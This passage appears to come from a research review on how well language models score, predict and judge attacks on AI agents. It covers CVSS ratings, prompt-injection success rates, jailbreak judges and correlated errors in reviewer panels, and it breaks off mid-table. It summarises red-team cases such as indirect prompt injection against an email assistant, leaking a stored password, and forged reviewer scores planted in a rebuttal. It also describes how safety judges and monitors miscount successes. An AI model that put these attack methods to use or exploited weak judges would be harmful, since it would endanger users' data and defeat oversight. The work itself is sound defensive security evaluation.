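One mistake models make is to rate harm that a report only suggests as if the report had demonstrated it. In one report, an attacker could overwrite files, and the author added that someone might use this to install a login key. The correct grade for confidentiality was None, because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating chose High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files could let an attacker run code, which could then expose data. If an attack design for the email assistant mentioned that stolen mail might contain a password reset link, the reviewer model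 could make the same mistake and score the loss of the user's bank account.

Models also confuse the size of the harm with a change of Scope. All eight got the Word example wrong, apparently because compromising a whole computer sounds like crossing a boundary. That error inflates the score, but models also make the opposite one. Pan and colleagues gave three models 72 reports of stored cross-site scripting, where Scope should be Changed, and without examples in the prompt, the best model was right on only 11. In one case, the model understood the flaw but argued that Scope was Unchanged because both parts of the website had the same owner. With similar past cases in the prompt, accuracy rose to 59 of 72. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models' main problem is unfamiliarity with CVSS conventions, which a prompt can supply, rather than a poor understanding of the flaws.

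Finally, models often mistook missing information for evidence of severity, remarking that a report was incomplete and rating it higher for that reason. CVSS assessors are supposed to score what the evidence supports, although the CVSS user guide recommends assuming a "reasonable worst case" for code libraries, so the models' habit is sometimes defensible. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that a high score requires only one plausible path to serious harm, while a low score requires that there be no such path, which reports rarely establish. I find it hard to see how any review done on paper could avoid this problem.

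 That applies with full force to attack designs, which describe a way in and seldom list everything that might block it.

Some errors were arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model both answered 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0. Teams can avoid such errors by asking a model only for the eight grades and calculating the score with ordinary software.

The direction of the error may depend on who wrote the document. In the questionnaire study by Pinto and colleagues, the models, which included ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, consistently rated risk lower than the professionals did. A company answering a security questionnaire describes its safeguards, while a bug hunter has reason to make a flaw sound severe, because severe flaws earn more. The models' ratings may reflect the writer's slant. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, reviewer models will tend to overrate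 the severity of attack designs, because the designer usually wants the attack to look dangerous.

### Shorter descriptions and better evidence

Jafarikhah and colleagues report figures that look much better. They gave six models the official descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws, usually only a few sentences long, and asked for the eight grades. GPT-5 did best, getting an average of 78.99% of the grades right. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 57.40%.

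A severity score depends on all eight grades, though. If GPT-5's errors on the different metrics were independent, it would get all eight right only about 15% of the time. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster on difficult flaws. A set of grades with errors can also still produce the right severity level. Even so, getting 79% of grades right is consistent with the poor results on severity levels in *Narratives Mislead*.

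The models were good at judging whether an attacker could work over a network but worse at judging harm. GPT-5 got only 67.95% of Availability grades right, and on Attack Complexity it did less than a percentage point better than always choosing the most common answer would. A frequent error on User Interaction was rating an attack as needing no action from a user when it did need one. For the email assistant, that mistake alone would raise the severity score from 6.5 to 7.5.

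Combining the models helped very little. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained classifiers to combine the six models' answers, and the best of these averaged 79.54% on flaws held back for testing, against 78.55% for GPT-5 alone. The largest gain was 3.08 points, on Scope. A review panel that took a simple vote would probably gain even less, because it would lack the classifiers' training on thousands of flaws with known answers. The models also tended to fail on the same flaws, which limits how many errors any method of combining them can correct.

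Giving models better information has more potential to improve their ratings. Pan and colleagues built a system called EAVA, in which helper models summarise the screenshots and long code extracts in a report and add a description of the affected software. A small model trained on past assessments then has to cite evidence from the report before it chooses each grade. EAVA reached an F1 score of 0.672 on severity levels. F1 penalises both missed cases and false ones, and a perfect score is 1. Three larger models given only prompts scored between 0.405 and 0.572, and an older classifier built for the task scored 0.587.

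In one of their examples, a report on a file-synchronisation flaw didn't say whether an attacker could reach it over a network, but the software description settled the question by identifying the program as a cloud storage client. Without these descriptions, EAVA's F1 score fell to 0.646. The gain is modest, but a team reviewing attack designs can get it with little effort by telling the reviewer what the agent does and where it runs.

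Pan and colleagues also asked eight security practitioners to grade 40 flaws with EAVA's answers and evidence in front of them, which produced 320 grades. EAVA had disagreed with the official grade in 36 cases, and the practitioners chose the official grade in only 12 of those. In 18 of the other 24, Pan and colleagues concluded that the public information did not settle the grade or that the official grade was doubtful, so those 18 aren't clear evidence that the model misled the practitioners. Because the practitioners always saw the model's answer before giving their own, we can't tell from this study how much it swayed them.

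### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models in these studies are old. Feng and colleagues did not run the newest ones on their benchmark because of the cost, but they tried Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on four reports. Opus had software tools and a copy of the CVSS specification. It made no arithmetic mistakes and got the Word example right, though it may have memorized the answer.

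Opus still inferred chains of harm that nobody had claimed. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Opus reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. Feng and colleagues had another copy of the model rewrite the report to separate the author's claims from the observed effects, and Opus lowered its score to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the author had not claimed a takeover, lowered the score to 2.4. The form of a report can substantially change a strong model's rating, but this also gives whoever prepares the form considerable influence over the verdict.

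Outside firms checked larger samples of findings that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, the firms confirmed that rating for 1,094 of the 1,587 findings that proved real, so the model had overrated about three in ten real flaws. The samples left out everything the model had rated medium or low, so they could reveal only overrating, and even a model whose errors were random would appear to overrate severity.

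Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a smaller comparison that Echo, a software supply chain company, compiled for 27 published flaws rated by maintainers or independent scorers.

| Level | Mythos Preview's ratings | Ratings after outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Outside review changed 14 of the model's 27 severity ratings, lowering 13 of them. It left only one of the eight Critical ratings unchanged. The model matched the outside rating 48% of the time, though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 66%.

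Maintainers downgraded two of the flaws because an attacker would first need privileged credentials. One flaw was in Temporal Server, a workflow system, and required a privileged internal credential. Mythos Preview rated it Critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low. The other was in the storage system MinIO and required administrator-level credentials, and its maintainers settled on Medium. Maintainers may prefer low ratings for their own software, but anyone can check whether an attack requires these credentials. An attack design can be wrong in the same way if it depends on unstated access that an outsider would not have.

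WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog, relays a far more favourable finding from Anthropic's own security researchers, that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports and came within one level on 98%. The contractors may have known less than maintainers about how people deploy the software, and if they saw the model's rating first, it may have influenced theirs. For attack designs, the maintainers' ratings are probably the better guide, because an attack's severity depends heavily on how the particular agent is set up.

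A model's severity ratings can also change from one run to the next. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a post by the security firm Tenable, reports that the model gave different severity rankings for exactly the same prompt. A team that runs a prompt only once may mistake an unstable rating for a consistent one.

### Scores for attacks on language models

The closest precedent for scoring attack designs is Mansour Bahar and Wazan's *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI score 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, using CVSS and three other scales. They then averaged the results.

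One of the attacks was indirect prompt injection, the method used in the email example. Its CVSS score was 5.9, or Medium. It was rated High on two of the other scales and Immediate, the most urgent label, on the last. The three models had graded the loss of confidentiality as Low and the loss of integrity as High, but confidentiality matters more in the email example, where the attacker wants to read private mail. A general description of an attack technique doesn't specify the attacker's goal, so a score is of little use until the reviewer knows that goal.

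No expert scored the 56 attacks independently. Mansour Bahar and Wazan read the models' reasoning and questioned answers they thought were mistaken. For example, GPT-4o had rated one class of attack as affecting only confidentiality. They asked whether the attacks didn't also target integrity, given how they worked, and it changed its grade. When it gave two attacks identical scores, they asked for distinct ones and got them. A model that changes its answer under questioning may be correcting an error or simply agreeing with the questioner. The final scores partly reflect the two researchers' opinions, so they can't be used to test the models against human judgement.

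The researchers ran a separate check on nine software flaws with published scores. The models reproduced the whole CVSS vector for seven of them, but they may have recalled those vectors from training. The flaws had been public for years, and Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models can recall a flaw's vector when given its public identifier. On the only other scale in the check, SSVC, which sorts flaws by how urgently they need a fix, the models matched every grade for only one of the nine flaws. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to the passage of time, since attackers may have stopped exploiting some of the flaws. That could explain two cases, but not why the models also changed grades for technical impact, which should not decrease with age.

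The published CVSS scores also contain errors. Two attacks with identical vectors are scored 7.5 and 7.1, although the formula gives 7.5 for both. Two others are listed as 7.2 (High), but their vector gives 5.8 (Medium).

Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the small variation in scores to the scales. The models graded the Attack Vector as Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, so that metric barely distinguished one attack from another. The models may also have rated carelessly, and without human scores for the same attacks, there is no way to distinguish between the two explanations from their data.

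A survey with human ratings suggests that the scale is at least partly responsible. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) scored a long list of threats to systems built on language models, using both CVSS and a risk-rating method from OWASP. Many of their jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, also got the same CVSS score. The two methods often disagreed. OWASP's method rated six threats Critical, while CVSS rated none that high. Two threats had the same CVSS vector as the last row of the email table, which gives a score of 3.1 (Low), but OWASP's method rated both High. One reason is that OWASP's method considers how motivated an attacker would be, which CVSS ignores. A team comparing severity levels therefore has to make sure that everyone is using the same scale.

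Severity scores also don't cover threats that the reviewer failed to list. To find these omissions, a researcher would have to compare whole threat models, which set out who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The experts in the *ThreatForest* study helped to score attack trees written by models, which tests whether the trees are sound but not whether an expert would have thought of the same attacks. Moia and colleagues wrote threat models for four kinds of system and scored the threats separately for each, because the same threat can be easy to carry out in one system and hard in another. Human-written threat models like these could be a useful reference standard for reviewer models.

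### How well do experts agree with one another?

Experts are inconsistent too, which limits how closely a model can match their ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. Nine months later, 59 of them rated flaws again, and 68% of those changed a severity rating. This figure counts people rather than ratings, but it still shows that a single expert's score is an unreliable reference. The participants seemed aware of the problem, as 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

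Official scores can be just as far apart. Feng and colleagues found conflicting published scores for three reports, two of which had different severity levels on Huntr and in the US National Vulnerability Database. The flaw in changing email addresses scored 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the database. Huntr's score was based on an account takeover that the report never claimed, and Opus made the same assumption. Opus's original score of 6.1 was between the two official scores, so whether it was too high or too low depends on which one is used for comparison.

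This makes the 49.58% in *Narratives Mislead* hard to interpret. Nobody has measured how often independent experts would agree on those 240 reports, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from model error. Expert disagreement is a weaker explanation for the direction of the errors, because random differences between experts should make a model's ratings appear too low about as often as too high.

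Feng and colleagues suggest collecting several independent vectors for each report, with reasons, and accepting any that experts can defend. For the email assistant, 6.5 and 7.4 could both pass if the reviewer explained which authority boundary the attack did or didn't cross. A reviewer would still lose marks for reaching a higher score by inventing a further attack that isn't in the design.

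## Can models tell whether an attack on an agent works?

Assigning a severity score means assuming the attack succeeds. To judge whether it would, a model can either predict the result from the written design or read the record of a finished run and recognise what happened. Researchers have often tested recognition, and the judge models' performance ranged from close agreement with people to little better than guessing. No published study appears to have tested prediction directly, by having models assess attack designs against agents and then running the attacks.

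### Predicting success before a run

In the closest test, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models estimated how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For two benchmarks, the researchers hid one agent's success rate and gave the models the rates and descriptions of all the others (19 agents in one, 22 in the other). For a third, they hid one entry in a table of ten agents and three types of task. When similar predictions were grouped, the predicted and actual rates differed by an average of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points (the expected calibration error).

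Those are good estimates, but the panels were filling a gap in a table of known results, and they were estimating an agent's general skill rather than whether one attack would work on one target. A reviewer of the email attack starts without such a table, so a team that has already tested similar attacks on the same assistant should show the reviewer its results.

Models do much worse when they have only a prompt to judge from. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), models rated from 0 to 9 how confident they were that they would follow a prompt. Each model rated 1,200 prompts, half of which it had followed, and the ratings were close to random guessing. The prompts were ordinary instructions rather than attacks, but predicting whether an email assistant will obey a hidden instruction is a similar task.

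Signals taken from inside the model predicted its behaviour better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how far a target model internally treated an attacker's text as its own reasoning. Across 626 attempts to make models answer harmful requests, the success rate rose almost steadily with this measure. Rewriting the text in a different style lowered the measure and made attacks fail. A reviewer with only a written design can't see this measure, and two wordings that look equally persuasive may have very different effects.

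### What a written design leaves open

*Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) treats the attack success rate as a property of one prompt on one target model. For agents, the rate also depends on the agent's tools and defences and on the number of attempts.

The effect of the target model is clearest in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), which ran 945 contests between an attacker model and a defender model. Each of the 21 scenarios gave the defender a job and a rule that the attacker tried to make it break. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

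In one scenario, the defender was a coding assistant with an earlier user's password in its context. Opus leaked the password in 60% of contests, and the other two models in 7% each. In another, the attacker put forged reviewer scores into an author's rebuttal to get a weak paper accepted, and this worked only on Gemini. Each percentage came from just 15 contests, so Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios using 60 contests instead.

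| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked password, first test | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Leaked password, repeat | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Forged scores, first test | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Forged scores, repeat | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Across all the scenarios, attackers beat Opus least often (7.9% of contests) and Gemini most often (16.8%). In the password scenario, the order of these two models was reversed, so a reviewer who relied on the averages would have wrongly expected Opus to resist better than Gemini.

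Kendall's W measures how consistently the scenarios rank the models. In each scenario, the model that loses least often gets rank 1 and the one that loses most often gets rank 3, with ties sharing ranks. If S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total, then for m scenarios and n models

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

If all 21 scenarios ranked the models in the same order, the rank totals would be 21, 42 and 63, giving S = 882 and W = 1. The published counts give totals of 37 for Opus, 41 for GPT-5.4 and 48 for Gemini, so S = 25 + 1 + 36 = 62 and W = 0.07. Correcting for ties raises W to 0.13. Jain and colleagues reported 0.21 in their ICML abstract, but either figure indicates little agreement between the scenarios' rankings. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because 15 contests are too few to separate models of similar strength and seven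 scenarios ended in three-way ties. The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation for the two large reversals.

Knowing that a model is newer isn't enough to tell whether an attack will work on it either. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) replayed one set of attacks against several GPT-5 versions and found that the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. But in Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Anthropic's chat models, 8.19% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.72% against the older Fable 5. Franco used a stronger attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the difference.

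The number of attempts can matter as much as the target. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, attackers won 3 of 945 in the first round and 108 by the fifteenth, and the rate was still rising. Suppose a hidden instruction fools the email assistant once in a hundred tries. If the tries are independent, an outsider who sends 15 messages succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

and with a success rate of one in ten, the probability is about 79%. Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than this. In a smaller experiment with 15 attempts per contest, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. A verdict that the email attack "won't work" could therefore be right about a single message and wrong about a determined sender. Even *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which estimates how often failures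 will appear over very many queries, starts from a measured sample of queries.

A defence can stop one attack and have no effect on another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradicted the main material. The forged scores went from succeeding in 13 of 45 contests to succeeding in none, but the password attack succeeded in 18 of 45 with or without the paragraph. Memory also helped, as the same attacker won 57.4% of contests against defenders that forgot earlier rounds and 31.5% against defenders that remembered them.

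*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in agents that carried out commands. It tested 56 prompt-injection attacks on 19 models that worked through a command line in isolated test environments. On selected vulnerable tasks, explicit warnings about injected instructions cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Paraphrasing the material before the agent read it also lowered the average, but slightly raised the success rate against two of the five models tested.

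The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When the same researchers moved successful attacks to Claude Code or Codex CLI and kept the model and task the same, 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. Some of that drop would be expected even with the original software, because attacks that succeeded once will sometimes fail when repeated. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, they worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model and 11.8% of the time on a different model.

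Access to the agent's code would help a reviewer with some of this. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system that searches an agent's source code for paths from material an attacker controls to a sensitive action, such as running a command. It treats these paths only as candidates, because the code alone does not show that an attack would work. Finding no path is more informative, because if the email assistant cannot send mail, the reviewer can reject the attack design without predicting the model's behaviour.

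### Recognising success from a record

Judging an attack after it has run is easier than predicting whether it will work, because the model, tools and defences are already fixed. The judge model still has to decide what counts as success. Most comparisons of judge models with human labels cover jailbreaks, where success means getting harmful text from a chat model, rather than attacks that make an agent take an action.

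*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. The study ran five kinds of attack on four chat models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, about 22%. The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. On direct requests with no added attack technique, one of these judges scored 45% to 58%, depending on which model had written the response.

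False alarms like these inflate attack success rates, especially for attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variations of a request. A judge that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless responses would report about ten false successes in 10,000 of them.

However, the coin-flip comparison applies to difficult cases. The researchers labelled only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful, so they left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and any harmful responses that judge had missed. The four judges were specialised safety classifiers, so the result may not hold for the strongest general models.

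Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided this selection by labelling all 1,040 responses to one attack on two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled them and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The team then compared eight evaluators with these labels. Agreement with the labels was highest for GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question and written criteria for harm (kappa 0.81), and lowest for OpenAI's moderation classifier (0.21). The table gives the errors of four evaluators and the success rates their verdicts imply.

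| Evaluator | Successes missed, of 48 | False successes | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's classifier estimated an attack success rate within about a percentage point of the rate based on human labels, but only 13 of the 58 successes it reported were real. Its 92% agreement with the human labels is also misleading, because nearly all the attacks failed.

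These errors can change which model looks safer. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3, and OpenAI's classifier made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference. Rankings change less when the models differ more. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword search and a judge model gave different success rates but ranked 79 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The success rates can differ widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% by keyword search and 2.7% by a judge model.

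Judges can also miss nearly every success. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) asked eight models to sort responses to jailbreaks into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. In one set of 900 responses, the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliance, yet the two models agreed on 78.0% of the responses, mostly because both recognised the refusals. The smaller models tended to mislabel harmful answers as evasions when the answers were framed as fiction or history. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal this failure without human labels.

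Human annotators found even more compliance than the reference judge did. In samples from two of Bin Safi's sets, they labeled 27.1% and 28.2% of responses as compliant, compared with the judge's 16.5% and 14.9% for the same responses. The size of the gap is uncertain because the samples had only 99 and 89 rated responses and the annotators used a slightly different set of labels. Still, the judges here undercounted successes, while those in *A Coin Flip for Safety* overcounted them. A team can't correct a judge's success rate until it knows whether that judge overcounts or undercounts on the kind of material the team works with.

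More recent models still differ in how strictly they judge whether an attack worked. Franco had five of them, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, re-examine 6,840 apparent jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of them, while Gemini confirmed only 20.0%. Without human labels, we can't tell which was more accurate.

### Judging what agents did

For attacks on agents, the best comparison with human judgment comes from *INFUSE*. Three annotators read 219 runs and decided whether the hidden instruction had changed what the agent did or decided to do. They agreed well with one another (kappa 0.85). A majority vote of three small judge models from different developers agreed with the human consensus at 0.92. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three judges, scored only 0.53 on its own and missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had complied.

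The researchers chose 100 of the runs because the judges had disagreed on them, so the sample makes a single judge look worse than it would on ordinary runs. The sample may also be misleading about whether that judge flags too many runs or too few. In a broader sample of 2,996 runs, GPT-4o-mini flagged 19.5% as compromised, while the majority vote flagged 17.6%. The low kappa is still a concern because GPT-4o-mini was the only judge used for the benchmark's headline success rates.

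Judging actions may be easier than judging harmful text, since a tool call either happened or didn't. Consistent with this, Owiredu-Ashley found high agreement with a rule-based scorer on logs that listed every tool call.

A team can do without a judge model when a successful attack leaves a record that can be checked. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) computed attack success and money lost directly from the tool logs. It used a judge model only for questions about the conversation, such as when the agent first recognised the attack, and the judge's kappa with human annotators on those questions was 0.86. *ExploitBench* (2026) applies a stricter test to software attacks. For some of the capabilities it measures, the attacking agent has to answer a challenge that changes randomly with each run, so merely claiming success earns no credit.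 For the email assistant, the team could put a unique code in a dummy message and check whether the code arrives in a test inbox.

The choice of what to check can still change the result. Jain and colleagues used fixed rules to check the defenders' text, since their contests involved no real tools. A broader rule, which also counted protected text in quotations and refusals, raised the number of attacks counted as successful from 108 to 152. Opus lost fewer contests than GPT-5.4 under the original rule (25 versus 30) but more under the broader one (48 versus 34). Some of the extra cases only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the broader rule is not necessarily better.

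Automatic checks can also misread an action. In *INFUSE*, the judge and the environment checks disagreed on 10.8% of runs, and in about three quarters of these, only the judge reported a compromise. In a sample that the researchers read, the agent had typically begun to follow the hidden instruction without producing the result that the check looked for. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had done something for the user's own task that happened to match the attack. *AgentLens* (2026) notes a similar weakness, and its researchers inspected the evidence for each confirmed vulnerability by hand. An environment check is the better standard for whether private mail left the mailbox, but a judge may notice that the assistant tried and failed to send it.

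### From judging runs to reviewing designs

A model's accuracy in judging whether an attack worked is no evidence that it can predict whether an attack will work. Poor judging also doesn't prove that a model would review attack designs poorly, because many of the judges' mistakes came from misreading the style of a response, and a reviewer has only the design to read.

A model can recognise an attack without knowing whether it works, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separately measures how well prompt injection detectors catch successful attacks and failed ones. The same problem applies to models that review attack designs. Every design describes an attack, so recognising hostile intent doesn't help the reviewer judge whether the attack would work.

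Both jobs also need a definition of success. The best judge that Wan and colleagues tested had written criteria, although its prompt differed from the others in other ways too. If a design doesn't define success, two reviewers may disagree about the email attack only because one counts an attempted message and the other counts a delivered one. A better question would specify the model version, the tools and the defences, and ask how likely the dummy message is to reach the test address within 20 attempts. The team could then check the answer by running the attack.

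Some safeguards for judging attacks that have been run are much less useful for reviewing designs. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), three judges vote on whether an attack succeeded, and the system discards any success whose supporting quotation does not appear in the record. A reviewer can only quote the design, which can show, for example, that the attacker plans to have the assistant send an email, but not that the assistant would send it.

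## Does agreement among several models show that they are right?

Agreement among reviewer models is some evidence that a threat assessment is right, but it is usually much weaker than the same number of independent votes would be, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The studies below tested panels of models on exam questions, code, medical cases and finished attacks, not untested attack designs against agents, so their exact figures may not carry over to design review.

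### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose five reviewers are each right 70% of the time about whether an attack like the one on the email assistant would work. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake about a design tells you nothing about whether the others are mistaken too. The majority is right when at least three of the five are:

three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

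four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360

five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

total ≈ 0.837

The panel is right about 84% of the time, 14 points better than any of its members. With nine such reviewers, the figure rises to 90%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), the main argument for using a panel.

Now drop the assumption of independence. Suppose that on half the designs all five reviewers give the same answer for the same reason, perhaps because they all assume that the assistant can send mail without the user's click. On those designs the panel is no better than one reviewer:

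0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.837 ≈ 0.768

The panel is now right about 77% of the time, so it has lost half its advantage over a single reviewer. Unanimous verdicts lose even more of their advantage. When the reviewers are independent, all five are right on 16.8% of designs and all five are wrong on 0.2%, so a unanimous verdict is right nearly 99% of the time. When they share answers on half the designs, all five are right on 43.4% and all five are wrong on 15.1%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 74% of the time, barely better than asking one reviewer.

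The theorem also assumes that each reviewer is right more often than not. If a design misleads the reviewers so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five independent reviewers is right about 32% of the time.

### How often models share a mistake

The largest study of shared mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

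For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance, but the gap is large.

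Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM, after controlling for the other factors measured. A shared base architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

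The 60% figure measures how often the two models gave the same answer on questions they both got wrong. It doesn't measure how often they both fail on the same question, and it isn't a correlation coefficient, so it can't be used in a formula that needs one. The measure is useless for a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the email attack works, because two reviewers who are both wrong must have given the same answer and the share is always 100%.

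### How many independent votes a panel is worth

For verdicts, the useful quantity is the correlation between reviewers' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics turns it into an equivalent number of independent reviewers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example where five reviewers share their answers on half the designs, ρ is 0.5, so the panel is equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers (5 / 3). The formula measures how much independent information the votes provide, but it doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.

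Two studies from 2026 measured ρ for real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. ρ averaged 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each model's measured accuracy didn't solve the problem, and a team needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

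In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) included more recent models. They asked judges to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known answer.

| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Average judge right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
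| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from three developers, yet they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the leading models, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among the Gemini models, so using different developers barely helped. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which is a little closer to threat assessment, the majority vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 68%, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

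Adding five weak models to the six-model panel doubled its independent information, but the larger panel's vote was not the most accurate on the 400 pairs. It was the most accurate on the safety pairs, at 71.3%. Adding independent reviewers helps only if they are accurate enough, which depends on the task.

### Readiness to approve, and the minority veto

Many shared errors also lean toward leniency. The figures on lenient judges that Agarwal cites come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which had 14 models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid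 feedback (83.8%). The newest of these judges date from 2025, and later models may be stricter.

Majority voting can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. When Jain and colleagues took a simple majority vote of 14 judges, it caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. They therefore tried a minority veto, which let any four judges reject a piece of feedback. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

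About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so 1,000 comments would include about 75 invalid ones and 925 valid ones. The veto would reject about 23 of the invalid comments and 42 of the valid ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. The other 52 invalid comments would still get through. If half the comments were invalid, the same error rates would give about 155 correct rejections and 23 mistaken ones. The threshold of four also came from the labelled data, so a team without labels would not know where to set it.

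The harm from a mistaken veto depends on what the panel is deciding. If it is deciding whether the email attack would work, a mistaken veto dismisses a real attack. If it is deciding whether a defence is good enough, a mistaken veto only sends a sound defence for more testing. The second error usually does less harm, so a minority of the panel should be able to require more testing but not to dismiss an attack.

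*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found a similar trade-off when a seven-model panel judged code. On close votes, the panel accepted 53.6% of incorrect code and rejected 33.7% of correct code. On other votes, it accepted 39.1% of incorrect code and rejected 7.5% of correct code. The panel was too lenient overall, but its wrongful rejections rose much more steeply on close votes than its wrongful approvals did. A veto triggered by a few dissenting votes may therefore reject a lot of good work.

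The threshold also matters for real attacks. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* kept each vote from the five judges re-examining apparent jailbreaks, so it could recalculate the attack success rate under different rules.

| Votes needed to count a success | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
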